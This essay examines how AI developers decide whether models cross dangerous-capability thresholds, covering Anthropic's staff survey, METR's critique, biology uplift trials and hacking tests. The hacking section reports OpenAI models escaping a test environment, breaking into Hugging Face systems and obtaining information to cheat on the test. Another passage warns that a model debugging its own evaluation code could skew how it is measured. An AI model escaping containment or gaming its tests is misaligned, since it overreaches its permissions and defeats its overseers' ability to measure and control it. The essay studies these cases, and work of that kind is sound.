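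The DNA screening test may have gone so long without a model passing it because it requires a model to do two hard things reliably for ten different pathogens. If a model could help an attacker without doing all of that, models would keep failing the test after they had become dangerous.

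## What did developers rely on once the tests were passed?

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed most of Anthropic's automated tests for research automation and state weapons, so Anthropic could no longer use low scores to argue that the model was below its thresholds for those capabilities. To decide which safeguards the model needed, Anthropic relied on staff opinions and trials with biologists. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had crossed neither threshold, but it was unsure enough about research automation that it met the requirements for crossing that threshold anyway. Later that month, Anthropic adopted a policy that puts less weight on thresholds.

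### Asking the staff

To judge whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the research automation threshold, Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic included people from general research and infrastructure roles. However, it acknowledged that people with less experience of a model are less able to judge it.

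Eleven people answered that replacement was unlikely. Three thought it likely with the improvements, and two thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job. Several of these five had also given answers that seemed to contradict this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It summed up the survey as 0 of 16 in favour.

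A result of 0 out of 16 is far more reassuring than 5 out of 16, and the follow-up accounted for the whole difference. Anthropic had not set a rule-out threshold for the survey in advance. It expected a model that could replace researchers to get "many affirmative responses" in most or all areas of its work, but it hadn't decided how many counted as "many".

The comments are more informative than the vote. Some staff thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for entry-level research, because it sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day with some guidance. But they also said it lost track of large codebases, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and missed the effects of a change when no test covered them. Anthropic also looked at how its developers used the model and found a significant number of real tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but an entry-level researcher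 would have found straightforward.

Those everyday failures are good rule-out evidence, because a model that can't do the simple parts of a job can't do the whole job. However, they are evidence only about the model with the tools staff were using at the time. An experimental scaffold had more than doubled Opus 4.6's best result on the kernel task, and some respondents thought a powerful enough scaffold would let the model replace an entry-level researcher.

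Respondents also estimated how much the model increased their productivity, with answers ranging from 30% to 700% and a median of 100%. The work probably varies a lot from person to person, but a range that wide also suggests that the effect is hard to estimate.

Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations and to analyse the results. A model with harmful goals could use that role to influence how its abilities are measured. Anthropic found no sign of such goals and didn't consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, but it warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

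### METR's objections to the survey

The survey was also the main evidence for one conclusion of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the danger from the company's models together. The report concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and other unpublished material to check the argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

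One of their main objections was that the lowest probability a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought replacement almost impossible would have given the same answer as one who put the chance at 45%. If all 16 had put the chance at 30%, they would all have answered "unlikely", even though a 30% chance is not very low.

METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff read in the opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule the next safety level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered both the wording and the small sample minor problems.

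METR took the same view of the follow-up. Anthropic had gone back only to the people whose answers implied more risk, and METR pointed out that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pushed anyone, although METR saw only summaries of the exchanges. But even a neutral follow-up of this kind is likely to move the total toward lower risk. If any of the other eleven had misread the question and understated the risk, Anthropic would not have found out.

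One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR therefore thought it was inaccurate to say that no participant believed the model met the threshold. A more accurate summary would be that fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't answer directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

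METR had some objections that a better questionnaire wouldn't have resolved. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge the effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical that they could judge how much a model they had hardly used might improve with better tools. METR also thought that ruling out full automation was not enough, because progress could become dangerously fast if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the research direction.

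METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion mainly because it had evaluated Opus 4.6 itself and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating research in a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report. Months of uneventful use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence when it decided to release the model.

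For future surveys, METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and either a "below 1%" option or the freedom to enter any percentage. It also suggested tracking gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research, which might reveal an acceleration earlier. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but METR published it without redactions.

### Trials with biologists

For the state weapons threshold, Anthropic relied mainly on two uplift trials and on red-teaming by experts. In the virology protocol trial, people with doctorate-level expertise wrote step-by-step instructions for reconstructing a challenging virus. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the task and a marking scheme that counts up to 18 critical failures. Participants with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, and Anthropic reports that this was significantly fewer than participants without a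 model. Opus 4.6 did not meet Anthropic's rule-out threshold, an average below 1.8, which is reassuring because fewer failures would mean more usable instructions.

Anthropic had run the same trial on two earlier models, but it gave participants a different amount of time on each occasion.

| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
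| Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The more time participants had, the better they did. The trial therefore can't show whether Opus 4.6 is more or less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the gap in results, but elsewhere it cites Opus 4.6's slightly worse result as a reason the model doesn't cross the threshold.

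The three-day limit matters for the rule-out too, because a state weapons programme would have much longer. Such a programme would also need only one good protocol, but the threshold applies to the average, so a few excellent protocols could go unnoticed among many poor ones.

The second trial tested whether Opus 4.6 could raise good molecular biologists to a world-class level. Anthropic divided 20 people with doctorates into a group with the model and a group with only the internet. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on novel biological workflows, which several experts marked. Anthropic had registered in advance that it would consider the result worrying if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded.

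Participants with the model scored about twice as high as those without it, but the experts did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model speeds up research and brainstorming but does not provide the creativity that a novel threat would require.

Registering the criteria in advance makes this conclusion more credible, but the trial was very small. If ten of the 20 biologists had the model and none of them fully succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the success rate with the model is about 26%. A trial of this size could therefore miss a true success rate as high as one in four. A twofold improvement is also a large effect to set aside on the grounds that nobody reached the top standard.

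In red-teaming, over a dozen experts told Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was useful for summarising literature and generating ideas quickly, but could not consistently produce new insights. It invented citations, was overconfident and was poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model for a week, but Anthropic published no findings from those tests.

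Anthropic admitted that this rule-out was "less clear" than it would like. Some of the relevant information is restricted, so the company has a limited understanding of the likely attackers and the abilities they would need. A larger trial would measure the model's help more precisely, but Anthropic would still struggle to determine how much help is dangerous.

Trials are also slow and need many experts. In its review of the later Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR pointed out that Anthropic depends on evaluations of this kind. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, which saves effort but means that decisions about those models rest on comparisons with earlier ones.

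### Moving a threshold

In earlier rounds of the virology protocol trial, Anthropic treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, or 25% of the total, as an important sign of increasing capability. After further analysis and consultation with experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, or 10%, explaining that this better represents the difficulties people face when they try to carry out a complex protocol in the real world.

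Opus 4.5's average of 5.6 and Opus 4.6's 6.6 are above both the old and new thresholds, so the change made no difference to either result. It could affect the next model's. Average failures fell by 2.8 between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, although the extra time may explain much of that. Another fall of the same size from 5.6 would bring the average to 2.8, which would be reassuring under the new threshold but not under the old one.

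A rule-out threshold should be low enough that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass it. Anthropic's reason is sensible if a protocol with three critical failures doesn't work, but the concern here is state programmes, whose specialists might find and correct three errors that would defeat an amateur. Requiring near-perfect protocols reduces false alarms but risks missing a model that would be dangerous when experts use it.

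How far outsiders can trust a change to a threshold depends partly on when it was made. A developer who has seen several rounds of results knows roughly where the next model will score, and can set the new threshold above that score without meaning to. Anthropic doesn't say whether it changed the threshold before or after seeing the results for Opus 4.6. It published both the old and new thresholds, so readers can check that the outcome is the same under either. If it reports future trials against both, readers will also be able to see when the choice of threshold starts to change the outcome.

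Anthropic has reworded a capability threshold too. Its card for Opus 4.8 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, a policy-tracking site, the company calls this "a clarification of the intent" of the old one. It believed its past arguments that a model didn't cross the old threshold would also work for the new one. That claim is harder to check than the change from 4.5 to 1.8 because neither definition contains a number.

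### Safeguards without a finding

A developer that can't rule out a capability can apply stronger safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this with Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI did the same for biological risks with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and for cyber risks with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex.

This approach doesn't require the developer to know how likely the model is to be dangerous. In the earlier example, two developers put that probability at 13% and 45% after the same passing result. They could agree that the model needed protection without settling which figure was right.

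Anthropic took a similar precaution over research automation for Opus 4.6, even though it had decided that the model was below the threshold. Its policy required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and an affirmative case for any model that crossed the threshold. An affirmative case identifies the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend and explains how the company has reduced them. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a report meeting this standard for every frontier model more capable than that one, so that compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February, shortly after launch.

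The weaknesses of the staff survey had little effect on the safeguards for Opus 4.6, because the policy would have required the same security and the same kind of report even if all 16 people had said the model could replace a researcher. For state weapons, however, crossing the threshold would have required a higher level of safeguards, and Anthropic relied on its trials to argue that the model didn't need them.

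Precaution also depends on the safeguards working. To stop its models from helping with biological weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when the company first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the disclosure, reports that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and retroactively changed its assessment of the risk from known weapons, though it still considered that risk low.

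Contractors are probably less dangerous as a group than the general public, but Anthropic had justified releasing Opus 4 partly by these protections, which had a gap the company didn't know about for eleven months. Once a developer stops arguing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, it needs at least as much evidence about the model's safeguards as it previously needed about its capabilities.

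Stronger safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic expects its cyber classifiers for Fable 5.1 to block some harmless requests because it chose a wider safety margin while it improves them. Such disruption gives developers a reason to find out whether a model needs the protection, but they can postpone that question for a long time by applying safeguards as a precaution. Sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic still wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model crosses the lower weapons threshold.

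### Disqualifying weaknesses

A developer can also argue that a model has a weakness that prevents it from causing the harm, however well it does on tests. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier.

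A model crosses this threshold if it can stand in for the rare experts whose skills are currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not, because it had few new ideas, poor strategic judgement and technical calibration, and made mistakes that take significant expertise to notice. Reviewers found that some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more and others were guesses. The model also tended to settle on the same design whatever the prompt and, until challenged, reassured users that practical obstacles didn't matter.

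This is another inability argument, and it needs the same kind of support as a low test score. Developers must show that a dangerous model couldn't have the weakness and that users can't make up for it. A team with good biologists might supply the ideas itself and catch many of the mistakes. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward, so the weaknesses protect better against amateurs than against experts.

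The expert ratings support Anthropic's judgement. Red-teamers scored Mythos 5.1's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median score was 2, which means specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet given any model a 4. In a separate exercise, Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help, and reviewers rated their plans marginally feasible.

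Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group got a less reassuring result from a harmless version of the task, in which five teams planned how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Each team paired a specialist in using language models with a biologist, who was a plant-disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on three. The teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best team with a general microbiologist beat one of the plant-disease teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

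Anthropic agreed with the group that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That result is close to what the threshold describes, although five teams is a very small sample and the specialists were not necessarily world leaders. It also suggests that a model's weaknesses can matter less when someone skilled at using language models works with a biologist.

The weaknesses have lasted longer than many of the tests. In February, red-teamers complained about Opus 4.6's overconfidence and poor strategic judgement, and Anthropic was still reporting similar problems in September. But Anthropic is trying to fix them, because they also make the model less useful to ordinary scientists. Anthropic also notes that they may be worse in the helpful-only version its red-teamers used. If so, the released model could be more capable in this respect than the one Anthropic tested, which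 is another form of elicitation gap.

Anthropic was less confident about Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same line, calling its decision "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It restricted that model's help with biological research that could be misused, and later applied the same restrictions to Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Those restrictions should provide some protection if the judgement about weaknesses is wrong.

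Some outsiders are unconvinced by the weaknesses that developers cite. Anthropic cited Opus 5's unproductive checking of its own work and its tendency to over-engineer tasks. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 5* that the model looked slightly better than Mythos 5 on virology, and asked why Fable 5 should need stricter biological classifiers if Opus 5 could do without them.

### From thresholds to risk reports

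Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Section 2 of the unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, this version puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how the model changes the last assessment.

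The Opus 4.6 card already contained much of the reasoning for such a change. Anthropic wrote that parts of its higher thresholds involve "fundamental epistemic uncertainty" or need more sophisticated measurement. It expected future assessments of research automation to depend more on expert judgement, as its weapons assessments already did. In the later Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic wrote that its methods have to evolve because risks change as models become more capable and people use them in more settings. It added that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the necessary safeguards are already in place.

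A Risk Report can therefore argue that a model is safe without arguing that it is incapable. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims about models with goals their developers didn't intend. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Others are about whether the models have harmful goals and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they did. If a future model were good at acting covertly, the rest of the argument could still provide some assurance, whereas a rule-out provides none once the model passes.

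The disadvantage is that outsiders have more to judge and fewer fixed thresholds to judge it against. Anyone can see that a score of 0.6124 is above a threshold of 0.6, but whether a risk is "low" or "very low" depends on how the company weighs many pieces of evidence. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (models pursuing unintended goals) from very low to low. It kept its rating for automated research at low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* expresses less confidence in that rating because the best task-based tests had saturated.

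thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, had thought in February that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was "breaking down" and would not reliably get the right answer for Opus 5. When Opus 5 arrived in July, he complained that the autonomy tests were fully saturated, that Anthropic was "going on vibes", and that he saw no signs of a fix.

In August thezvi was more positive about the reports themselves. He wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of them at first, because Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. The gap in the classifiers is a good example, since no capability test would have revealed it. Publishing the reports also gave METR something to review. Disclosure and outside review make mistakes in Anthropic's judgements easier to find, though they don't make those judgements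 correct.

The new policy still has thresholds, but the August Risk Report lists changes to two of them, for AI research and novel weapons, since the previous report. In February, Anthropic was asking whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. By September, it was clearing Mythos 5.1 because it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI, and because the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones".

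Measuring the pace of progress answers METR's objection that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. But the comparison with staff has become more lenient, because a model that can do an entry-level job can still be far from replacing a senior scientist. And a sustained doubling of the pace is visible only after it has lasted for some time, so this measure could reveal a dangerous acceleration only once it was under way. Anthropic designed its 2023 tests to give a warning well before models reached the level of concern.

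Outside testing can partly make up for that delay. Before the release of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. It assessed whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during Opus 5.5's development, and whether using the finished model would do so now. Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment. METR said it was not verifying whether the model was below any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

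## Can a harder or more realistic test show that a model is dangerous?

A developer whose model has passed its proxy tests can learn more by watching people use the model on something close to the dangerous task. Active Site, an American nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus isn't known to cause disease. Half of the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had the strongest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without safety classifiers.

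The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the group with models for 21 of them.

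Because these numbers are small, the researchers combined all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical analysis, which they added after seeing the results. They estimated that a novice with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without it, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit and even some harm, but the estimated probability of a benefit is about 86%.

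The trial could easily have missed a real effect on its main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. From a base rate of 6.6%, doubling the odds of success would bring the rate to about 12%, and tripling them would bring it to about 17%. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting the doubling and a 73% chance of detecting the tripling. If it also had a 5% chance of finding an effect that wasn't there, a null result would be 0.28 times as likely with a tripling as with no effect (0.27 ÷ 0.95), and 0.67 times as likely with a doubling. A medical rule of thumb treats a likelihood ratio below 0.1 as strong evidence, so the trial doesn't firmly rule out either effect.

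The result also comes mostly from older models. For most of the trial, participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before.

### A probable false alarm

Models of that generation had already done well on knowledge tests. In an account of the trial published by METR (2026), Righetti, who helped run it, recalls that o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. If the dangerous capability is being able to get a novice through this workflow, o3 probably lacked it despite passing the virology test, which would make the pass a false alarm.

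One probable false alarm isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate. Researchers would need to know how much many different models actually help novices, and this trial tested a single generation of models as a group. Whether an alarm is false also depends on the harm in question, because a model that can't help a beginner succeed might still save an expert months of work.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards about a month before the trial began. The trial suggests that this decision may have come early, as it should if the safety buffer is working.

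How long the false alarm lasts depends on its cause. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice wrong answers or know what to ask next. Many made limited use of the models, and 40% never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone. If a lack of hands-on skill was the main barrier, better chatbots might make little difference.

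But the models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked participants' notebooks and chat records to see how much this mattered in the DNA task. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, of which only some were right, and just 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked.

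Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate in the laboratory may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. If all 60 had worked from a correct plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished the task, roughly twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who catch a model's mistakes may also be better in the laboratory.

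Rodriguez and colleagues, in a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Newer models could therefore help novices more, even if the novices' manual skills are no better. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest route to it needs only foundational laboratory skills. Active Site's trial gives them some support, since more than half of the novices without a model grew human cells.

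### Trials in which models helped

Novices have gained much more from models in trials on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. But in Active Site's trial, models from the same period made no clear difference to whether novices completed the laboratory work itself.

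Some of the 57 had experience of testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have been better at getting help from models than Active Site's participants. Only ten people did the written tests, each working sometimes with models and sometimes without. On a long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper, people did no better with models, scoring 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed the need to search the literature. If so, models helped with the other tasks partly by finding information, which a patient attacker might do without AI.

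Britain's AISI found that access to a model had a large effect on planning. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes them as almost five times more likely to write one, which is a bigger claim. If 30% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 67%, a little over double.

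Transformer also reports that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in AISI's internal studies. This is the closest thing to a positive laboratory result, but success with a model is evidence of uplift only if people without one do worse. Five people in Active Site's internet group completed the core tasks without AI.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a smaller study, had beginners carry out a common but complex laboratory procedure. Hong and colleagues list it among earlier pilots with ten or fewer participants. A study of that size can detect only a very large effect.

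| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | About 17% correct with models, 5% without |
| AISI's protocol study | Non-experts | Writing a protocol for recovering a virus | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 or fewer beginners | One laboratory procedure | No significant difference |
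| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks over eight weeks | 5.2% completed them with models, 6.6% without |

In these trials, the models clearly helped with written work, but any help in the laboratory was hard to detect. The comparison is rough because the trials differ in their participants, models and size. Still, these results are what one would expect if answering questions and writing plans are necessary but not sufficient for making a virus. By late 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models were outperforming PhD-level experts at writing protocols and at laboratory troubleshooting. If models improved further at either task, a developer would learn little about whether a novice could use the advice.

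### Hacking is easier to test

An attack on a simulated network uses many of the same skills as an attack on a real one but harms nobody. AISI has a simulated attack with 32 steps, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026. In May, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% range is 7–65% for the April result and 26–88% for the May one, so the improvement could be due to chance. But a model that couldn't link the steps together would be very unlikely to finish even once, so a completed run is strong evidence that a model can attack a network like this one.

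With so many steps, a small improvement can turn a fail into a pass. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of them to finish 30% of runs, and at 98.4% to finish 60%. A model that succeeded at 90% of steps would finish only about 3% of runs and would have a 71% chance of failing all ten runs, so it could get a reassuring score of zero when it was already close to a working attack.

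A real network may be harder to attack than a simulated one, particularly if staff are watching for intruders. In July 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS recounts that the models were taking an internal hacking test when they escaped their isolated environment. They exploited a previously unknown flaw, moved between systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

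The break-in is stronger evidence of danger than any simulation score, although one incident doesn't show how many other companies the models could have attacked. CSIS argues that after such containment failures, tests should not perfectly reproduce sensitive real-world systems.

OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking 25 days after it had been unable to rule that level out. The classification rested on more direct evidence than a pass on a proxy task. OpenAI described a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, which is very close to the danger the Critical level covers. Testers can safely check such a claim by running the exploit against real software on their own machines, while biologists have no similarly safe check. But OpenAI published few detailed results, so outsiders have to take much of the evidence on trust.

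### Righetti's gold standard

In a 2024 essay, Righetti proposed working backwards from a trial realistic enough to justify costly action. Researchers would ask a large group of non-experts to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each person would get $50,000 and a secure laboratory set up like a garage lab. They would have to find a protocol, buy equipment, get past suppliers' checks and learn the manual skills alone. They might have three months and be promised a large payment if they succeeded. If many more people succeeded with AI than without it, a sceptic could hardly object that the test had left out the hard parts.

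Active Site's trial is a step towards this, but it was easier because the laboratory was already equipped and stocked, and participants worked on separate tasks instead of carrying one project through. Hong and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their results whether novices could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project on their own. Even if the models had helped a great deal, a critic could have objected that the trial left out those steps.

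Righetti doesn't think money is the main obstacle. Writing for METR, he puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. His gold standard would cost more, since giving $50,000 to each of 153 people comes to $7.65 million, but AI companies could split the cost. Finding people who can run such a trial is harder. Active Site needed four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during the trial.

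A company can't use a result that arrives so late to decide whether to release its newest model. Righetti suggests running trials about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean, while developers keep using benchmarks for each new model. He acknowledges that this works only if a company can correct a mistake after release. The company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

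A realistic trial also teaches its volunteers skills that they could misuse. Righetti's essay suggests using a defective virus that would cause mild symptoms at worst, with an expert supervising. A trusted team working with law enforcement could carry out the most dangerous steps. These precautions make the trial safer but less realistic, so some of the sceptics' objections apply again.

There is also no agreement on what result should cause alarm. Righetti asks whether it would be enough if 5% of people succeeded, or whether it should take 50%. The comparison group also matters. If half of the people with AI succeeded and so did half of those without it, the situation would be very dangerous, but restricting the model would do little to improve it.

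Active Site's trial settled part of this argument by measuring how well novices do without AI. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results. The median predictions were that 12% of novices would succeed without models and 27% with them. The actual rates were 6.6% without models and 5.2% with them. The virologists were much further off, predicting 30% and 40%.

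Parry and colleagues also asked how a more worrying result would change forecasts. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 (one that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage) would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. An extra 0.4% chance of 100,000 deaths amounts to 400 expected deaths, which could justify expensive safeguards. But even with a fivefold uplift in a laboratory, most of these forecasters would still think such an outbreak very unlikely that year.

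A gold-standard trial is so hard that it could also miss a dangerous model. The novices might use the model badly, or three months might be too short. Suppose that 30% of dangerous models pass the trial and only 1% of harmless ones do. If the probability of danger starts at the usual 10%, a pass raises it to 77%, but a fail lowers it only to 7.3%.

The trial might also involve the wrong people. CSIS notes that attackers start with different amounts of money, equipment and expertise, so the same model may leave a novice far from causing harm but give a trained team the one thing it lacked. Anthropic's trials with expert biologists went only as far as written plans. Righetti expects laboratory trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

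### A ladder of tests

Developers can combine easy tests, which are good at ruling danger out, with hard ones, which are better at ruling it in. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous. The easy test is the one from that example, which 98% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones pass. The hard test is the imaginary gold standard. Between them is a test that 80% of dangerous models and 15% of harmless ones pass. Every model that passes a harder test also passes the easier ones.

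| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy test | 2 | 450 | 0.4% |
| Passes the easy test, fails the middle test | 18 | 315 | 5.4% |
| Passes the middle test, fails the hard test | 50 | 126 | 28% |
| Passes the hard test | 30 | 9 | 77% |

Without the middle test, more than half of all models would pass the easy test and fail the hard one, and the developer could say only that each had a 13% chance of being dangerous. The middle test divides these models into a group with a 5.4% chance and a group with a 28% chance. That is useful, but half of all dangerous models are in the 28% group, where the developer has neither reassurance nor proof of danger. More tests would divide the models further, but each would need its own evidence of how often dangerous and harmless models pass. A trial like Active Site's provides that evidence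 for one generation of models at a time.

The mid-2025 models were around the middle of a ladder like this. They did well on virology questions and helped novices answer them, but had no clear effect on whether novices completed the laboratory work. If a newer model did help novices in the same laboratory trial, it would be further up, but the developer would still have to ask whether novices could obtain the materials and manage the whole project.

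Developers are adding more realistic tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI says that tests based on figures from scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that are part of everyday work. A model that does well on these tasks might be better at helping a novice whose experiment has gone wrong, but no novices take part in the test.

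Turner quotes OpenAI's descriptions of other new tests for GPT-6.2. In one, the model must predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 results that academics had not yet published, so a model can't easily succeed by recalling the literature, but 21 results are too few for a precise score. The simulated laboratory project, for which OpenAI had no threshold of concern, assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility. Success there would be evidence of what a well-equipped laboratory could do with the model, but much weaker evidence of what a novice with basic equipment could do.

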